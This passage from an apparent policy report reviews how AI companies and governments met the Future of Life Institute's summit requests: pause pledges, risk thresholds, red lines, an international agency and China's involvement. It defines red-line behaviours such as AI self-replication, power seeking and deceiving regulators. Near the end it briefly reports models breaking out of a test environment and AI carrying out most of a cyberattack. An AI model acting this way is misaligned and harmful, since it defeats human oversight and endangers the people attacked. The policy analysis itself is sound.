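The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, in February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow on its own. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.

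The Seoul pledges allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so these revisions aren't necessarily breaches. But they undermine the fourth promise, the one closest to what FLI wanted. If a company can relax its safeguards because a rival has done so, it no longer has a fixed point at which it must stop.

Outside testing has advanced further, though FLI's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing of a model finished only after staff had used it widely inside the company. Anthropic's framework commits the company to third-party audits. Outsiders test some models, but the developer usually sets the terms, so FLI's request for independent verification has been partly met.

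### The search for shared thresholds

If governments agreed on thresholds, companies would no longer be free to choose their own. Bello had asked for jointly created risk thresholds, and the ministers at Seoul said they planned to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, which was firmer than the ministers' wording.

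Much of the follow-up took place at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It invited public comments until 10 September 2024 (OECD, *Seeking your views*) and then surveyed experts. Of the 379 invited, 166 took part and rated 98 statements (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*).

The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Most also thought that a company should tell the public when it crosses one. Current practice falls short of that. OpenAI told FLI in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The experts disagreed about the role of training compute, how many thresholds there should be and how to justify each one. They weren't asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may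 have made support for them look stronger than it was.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a panel on risk thresholds for AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a debate over whether AI could adopt numerical limits like those in older industries. US aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for AI, because frontier models are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when engineers began to discuss thresholds for it.

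The panel left questions open, including what to do when a company crosses a threshold. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations had urged governments to agree on concrete actions in Paris. Six months after the summit, Schuett and colleagues still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The ministers' plan had produced useful research, but not the proposals they had hoped to consider before Paris.

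### Five red lines

FLI wanted some limits that no safeguard could lift. Bello asked the French hosts to establish red lines on five risks, building on what she called an emerging consensus among Chinese and Western experts. She named the five without defining them. They match the headings of a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024, which gives them roughly these meanings:

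- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** an AI system can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.
- **Power seeking:** it acts to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** it makes people substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** it can carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own.
- **Deception:** it can consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

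Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. This is stricter than the Seoul thresholds, under which a company may release a dangerous model once it has added good enough safeguards.

The difference between prohibiting the ability to attack and prohibiting actual attacks now matters in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance. A red line on the ability to attack would probably rule out such a model, even for people using it to find and repair flaws. A red line on actual attacks would allow that use, but nobody would know the model had crossed the line until it had attacked someone. FLI's entry says only "cyberattacks", without specifying which it meant.

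Governments did not adopt any of the five dangers as a red line at the Paris summit. Ministers at Seoul had already recognised that three of them could pose severe risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, deception, and autonomous replication. The ministers did not mention power seeking or cyberattacks by AI systems, and they did not prohibit anything.

### Can voluntary commitments hold?

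Voluntary commitments are quick to make and can include companies from many countries. Companies signed the Seoul pledges six months after Bletchley, before the EU's AI Act had entered into force. The signatories came from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe, and Z.ai signed although the Chinese government endorsed neither Seoul text.

Pledges can also become a basis for law, as the frameworks did for the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company includes it there. But a company can reduce its liability by writing a vaguer framework.

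FLI argues against relying on pledges because competition may reward profit over safety. In a summary of the Index, it says it publishes the grades to create reputational pressure in favor of safety. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so.

The record since Seoul mostly supports FLI. Most signatories published a framework, which requires little sacrifice from a company. The four companies weakened their promise to pause, a step that could lose a company its lead. Several developers also expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the US, which suggests that law achieved something the pledges alone had not.

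Conditional pledges are defensible because if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it, leaving the world no safer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. By FLI's account, however, their proposals depended on several well-resourced companies, in the US, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify, which no company can arrange by itself.

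## Regular summits, a global agency and the place of China

For companies to slow down together on verifiable terms, governments have to negotiate the terms and somebody has to check that companies keep to them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a summit every six months and a global agency, and it wanted China to take part from the start.

### How often governments meet

FLI suggested holding the second summit in May 2024, and it took place in Seoul that month, six and a half months after Bletchley. At Bletchley, the UK government had announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person one after a year.

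The gaps have grown ever since. Governments waited almost nine months for Paris and twelve for New Delhi. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That will be sixteen months after New Delhi. Geneva will be the fifth summit, whereas governments would have met eight times by then under FLI's original schedule.

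In her New Delhi paper, Bello warned that even an annual summit might be too slow. She cited an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. In November 2026 METR, the evaluator that produced the estimate, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly in software. At that rate, the increase between the two summits would be more than twentyfold.

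Governments have at least become better at planning ahead. Before Paris, Bello asked the French to announce future hosts early, and suggested Singapore because of its relative diplomatic neutrality. At New Delhi the president of Switzerland, also a neutral country, announced Geneva as the next venue, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

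### Two tracks

FLI also recommended splitting the summits in two. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) set out this plan in detail three days before FLI published its final Paris paper. Bello, FLI's summit lead, is one of the memo's 30 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

The plan responds to a familiar trade-off over the size of summits. A summit open to everyone has legitimacy but tends to produce weak agreements, while a small one can decide more but looks like a club of rich countries. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU took part, and France expected more than 90 countries in Paris.

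Velasco and colleagues propose a governance track for advanced AI with a limited membership. Members would be chosen by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its regulation and whether leading developers fall under its jurisdiction. They name the EU and 15 countries, including China and the US, as possible members. Members would set the track's agenda and choose each host two years ahead, and AI companies could observe. In a separate public-interest track, the host would set the agenda and could invite many more countries. A small permanent team would keep records from one summit to the next, and ministers and technical experts would meet between annual summits.

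The split would let a host promote its own priorities without crowding out frontier AI. But Brazil and Kenya, which both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are not on the list for the governance track. They would face the risks of advanced AI without taking part in the intergovernmental negotiations over it.

No host has adopted the plan. Switzerland's two priorities for the Geneva summit, using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy and safe, roughly correspond to the plan's two tracks. The Swiss have not announced a separate membership for either.

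### A blueprint for an agency

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to leave Bletchley with a working group that would design a global agency. The blueprint was to be ready for the second summit, and the UK would act as temporary secretariat until the agency could do its own work. FLI gave the agency, or bodies associated with it, three functions:

1. identifying risks;
2. promoting agreement on standards, such as limits that dangerous capabilities should not exceed;
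3. helping governments to implement and enforce those standards.

FLI said that no perfect template existed, but it pointed to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies or models. States would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each would write them into its own law and supervise its own developers. The IAIO would then check whether each country's rules and enforcement were good enough.

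Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries. If a government let its developers skip a required safety test, it would lose its certificate, and its companies would lose their customers in every certified country. A neighbour might prefer to keep buying from them, but enforcing the ban could be a condition of the neighbour's own certificate. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, so the usual difficulty of getting them to do so would help enforcement.

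The design borrows from the organisations that set standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, it would leave national regulators to deal with companies, so a government with a leading AI lab would not have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors. FLI's SSP proposes a more intrusive agency, which would approve the most powerful systems itself.

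In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the IAIO and draw others in. Whether this would work depends heavily on which players start it. If the US and China both stayed out, the members would have to give up most of the world's best AI and the goods made with its help, and they would probably suffer more than the countries they were trying to pressure. Customs officers would also struggle to identify those goods, because companies now use AI in so much of their work.

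Some researchers think no new international institution is feasible in the near future. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they would rather strengthen what already exists, including the UN, the standards bodies, the safety institutes and the summits.

This is roughly what governments have done. They set up no working group at Bletchley and had no blueprint ready for Seoul. In its final report, published in September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat and left a stronger institution for later, in case the risks became more serious. Bello overstates this by describing the report as a call for an international agency.

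### A coordinator for the safety institutes

By Seoul, FLI's main request was smaller: a coordinator for the AI safety institutes, which Bello presented as a step towards an agency.

The leaders at Seoul went part of the way, expressing a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations. They planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and sharing information and tools.

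The network got its coordinator in December 2025, almost nineteen months after Bello's request. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members meeting in San Diego gave the role to the UK and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex covered the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

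FLI's request was met, but the coordinator is a member government rather than an independent official, and nobody has presented the appointment as a step towards an agency. The UK government says its role is to help shape rigorous approaches to measurement.

In July 2026, the network's members met again in Seoul as they completed their first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results, bring out a model's full abilities and keep records. This is useful because a team that gives a model ten attempts at a task will report a higher score than a team that gives the same model only one.

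But the guidance took twenty months, and it covers how to measure a capability but not how much of it governments should consider too much. Bello's Paris requests to the institutes were more ambitious. She wanted quarterly scientific reports, a process for sharing their threat analyses, and a global fund for safety research.

The network's membership has not changed since the San Francisco meeting. The US is still a member, despite its government's hostility to global rules on AI. China and India are not members, although India has had a safety institute since January 2025.

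### Shared evidence

Governments did more to meet FLI's wish for a common understanding of the risks. At Bletchley they backed a scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as lead author. The interim version came out just before the Seoul summit and covered malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and a second edition appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit.

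FLI had not asked for a report of this kind in 2023. In its paper, it proposed a global database of AI incidents and recommended that governments seriously consider an international research institution for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders said they "may" monitor harms and safety incidents, but did not mention such an institution.

The UN has since added two bodies of its own, and the General Assembly agreed in August 2025 on how both would work. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on non-military AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that the meeting brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, far more countries than have signed any summit declaration.

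The report and the UN panel together do much of the risk identification that FLI wanted from an agency. The institutes' network does a little of the standard-setting, for test methods but not for limits on risk. No international body helps governments enforce standards comparable to FLI's.

### China and the independent experts

FLI told the British hosts to involve all the major AI powers, including China. It also urged the US and China to talk openly about AI despite their rivalry, as they might about climate change.

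Britain invited China, and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. This was a success for the summit and matched FLI's request. However, China was not part of the smaller group that discussed safety testing on the second day, and the leaders' session at Seoul also excluded it. Velasco and colleagues count China among the participants on the ministers' day at Seoul, but it is not among the signatories of the Ministerial Statement published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Chinese company Z.ai did sign the company pledges.

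For the Paris summit, Bello asked the hosts to give Chinese participants time in the ministerial session to present their research and practices. She argued that people outside China understand American AI research far better than Chinese research. She also wanted China to introduce its safety and evaluation groups to other governments. At the summit, China presented a new association of such groups, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and signed the Paris statement. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

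China has signed the main texts of three of the four summits, and the one it did not sign was the most specific about severe risks. It is also outside the institutes' network, which continues the technical work between summits. Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied too much on the network, China might feel excluded and lose interest. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. FLI wanted a single agency that included both the US and China, which a Chinese-led organisation without the US would not provide.

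FLI also wanted the British to balance companies with independent experts from universities and civil society. FLI was one of the civil society groups at Bletchley, so it is not the best judge of whether they succeeded. Many groups outside the summit thought they had not. In an open letter to Sunak, the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and more than a hundred other signatories complained that the event was closed and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. The dispute has since moved to the UN, where the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries at the Global Dialogue, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

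### Paris and the retreat from safety

The Paris statement is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. Its signatories wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and noted companies' voluntary commitments. They promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, or the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

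FLI urged countries not to sign. Tegmark's verdict was that the drafters had all but undone the work of Bletchley.

The two most prominent refusals came from the British and US governments, which had different complaints. Britain's, about global governance and national security, was fairly close to FLI's. The US gave no formal reason, but Vance's speech against excessive regulation makes it unlikely that the US wanted more about safety. FLI had spent two years asking for a unified global response, but it recommended the same step as the US government, which did not want one.

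The French approach has serious arguments in its favour. The open letter to Sunak had objected that Bletchley concentrated on speculative dangers from future systems while people were losing jobs or facing biased decisions because of systems already in use. FLI had partly recognised this problem when it proposed opening Bletchley with a session on the Robodebt and Dutch childcare scandals. A broader agenda also gives more countries a reason to attend. Velasco and colleagues accept that a summit only about advanced AI may seem too negative, but they worry that a very broad one would draw governments into general disputes over technology, such as how to regulate social media.

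Those are good reasons to add subjects, but not to drop the old ones, as the governments in Paris did. It was also easier to call the dangers "speculative" in February 2025 than it is now. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack in which, as Bello recounts, AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

### New Delhi

FLI published its New Delhi paper on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened and too late to change what governments were negotiating. In a new line of argument, Bello presented safety as a matter of national independence. A country that cannot test the AI its people use has to trust foreign companies or institutes, so she wanted every country to build the capacity to audit, evaluate and govern the systems deployed within its borders, wherever their developers are. The ministers at Seoul had covered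 only models developed in their own countries.

Few emerging economies could, acting alone, make an American or Chinese developer cooperate, so Bello suggested that they act together. India alone has a market of 900 million consumers. Together with other emerging economies, it could demand safety documents and tests before release to protect children and guard against catastrophe. She also proposed a joint ban on legal personhood for AI, so that companies could not shift responsibility onto their products.

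Like the IAIO, this approach uses access to a market to apply pressure, but it needs no new organisation and no agreement between the United States and China. It might work for consumer products, but it would do less about a model that a company keeps for its own research, because there is no sale to block.

Bello also expected governments to discuss a "CERN for AI", a public research facility that several states would run. She would require researchers to learn to evaluate the safety of advanced systems before they get access to its computing power. She wanted countries of the Global South to share in owning and governing it. She conceded that geopolitical rivalry would limit how much data and how many models the partners shared.

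More than 80 countries, including the US, the UK and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. That is the widest support any of these texts has had, partly because the declaration is voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The US could still sign because the declaration did not commit it to any. Governments did not agree to audit foreign models, bargain jointly with developers or found a CERN for AI. Bello had asked for shorter gaps between summits, but governments chose the longest gap yet.
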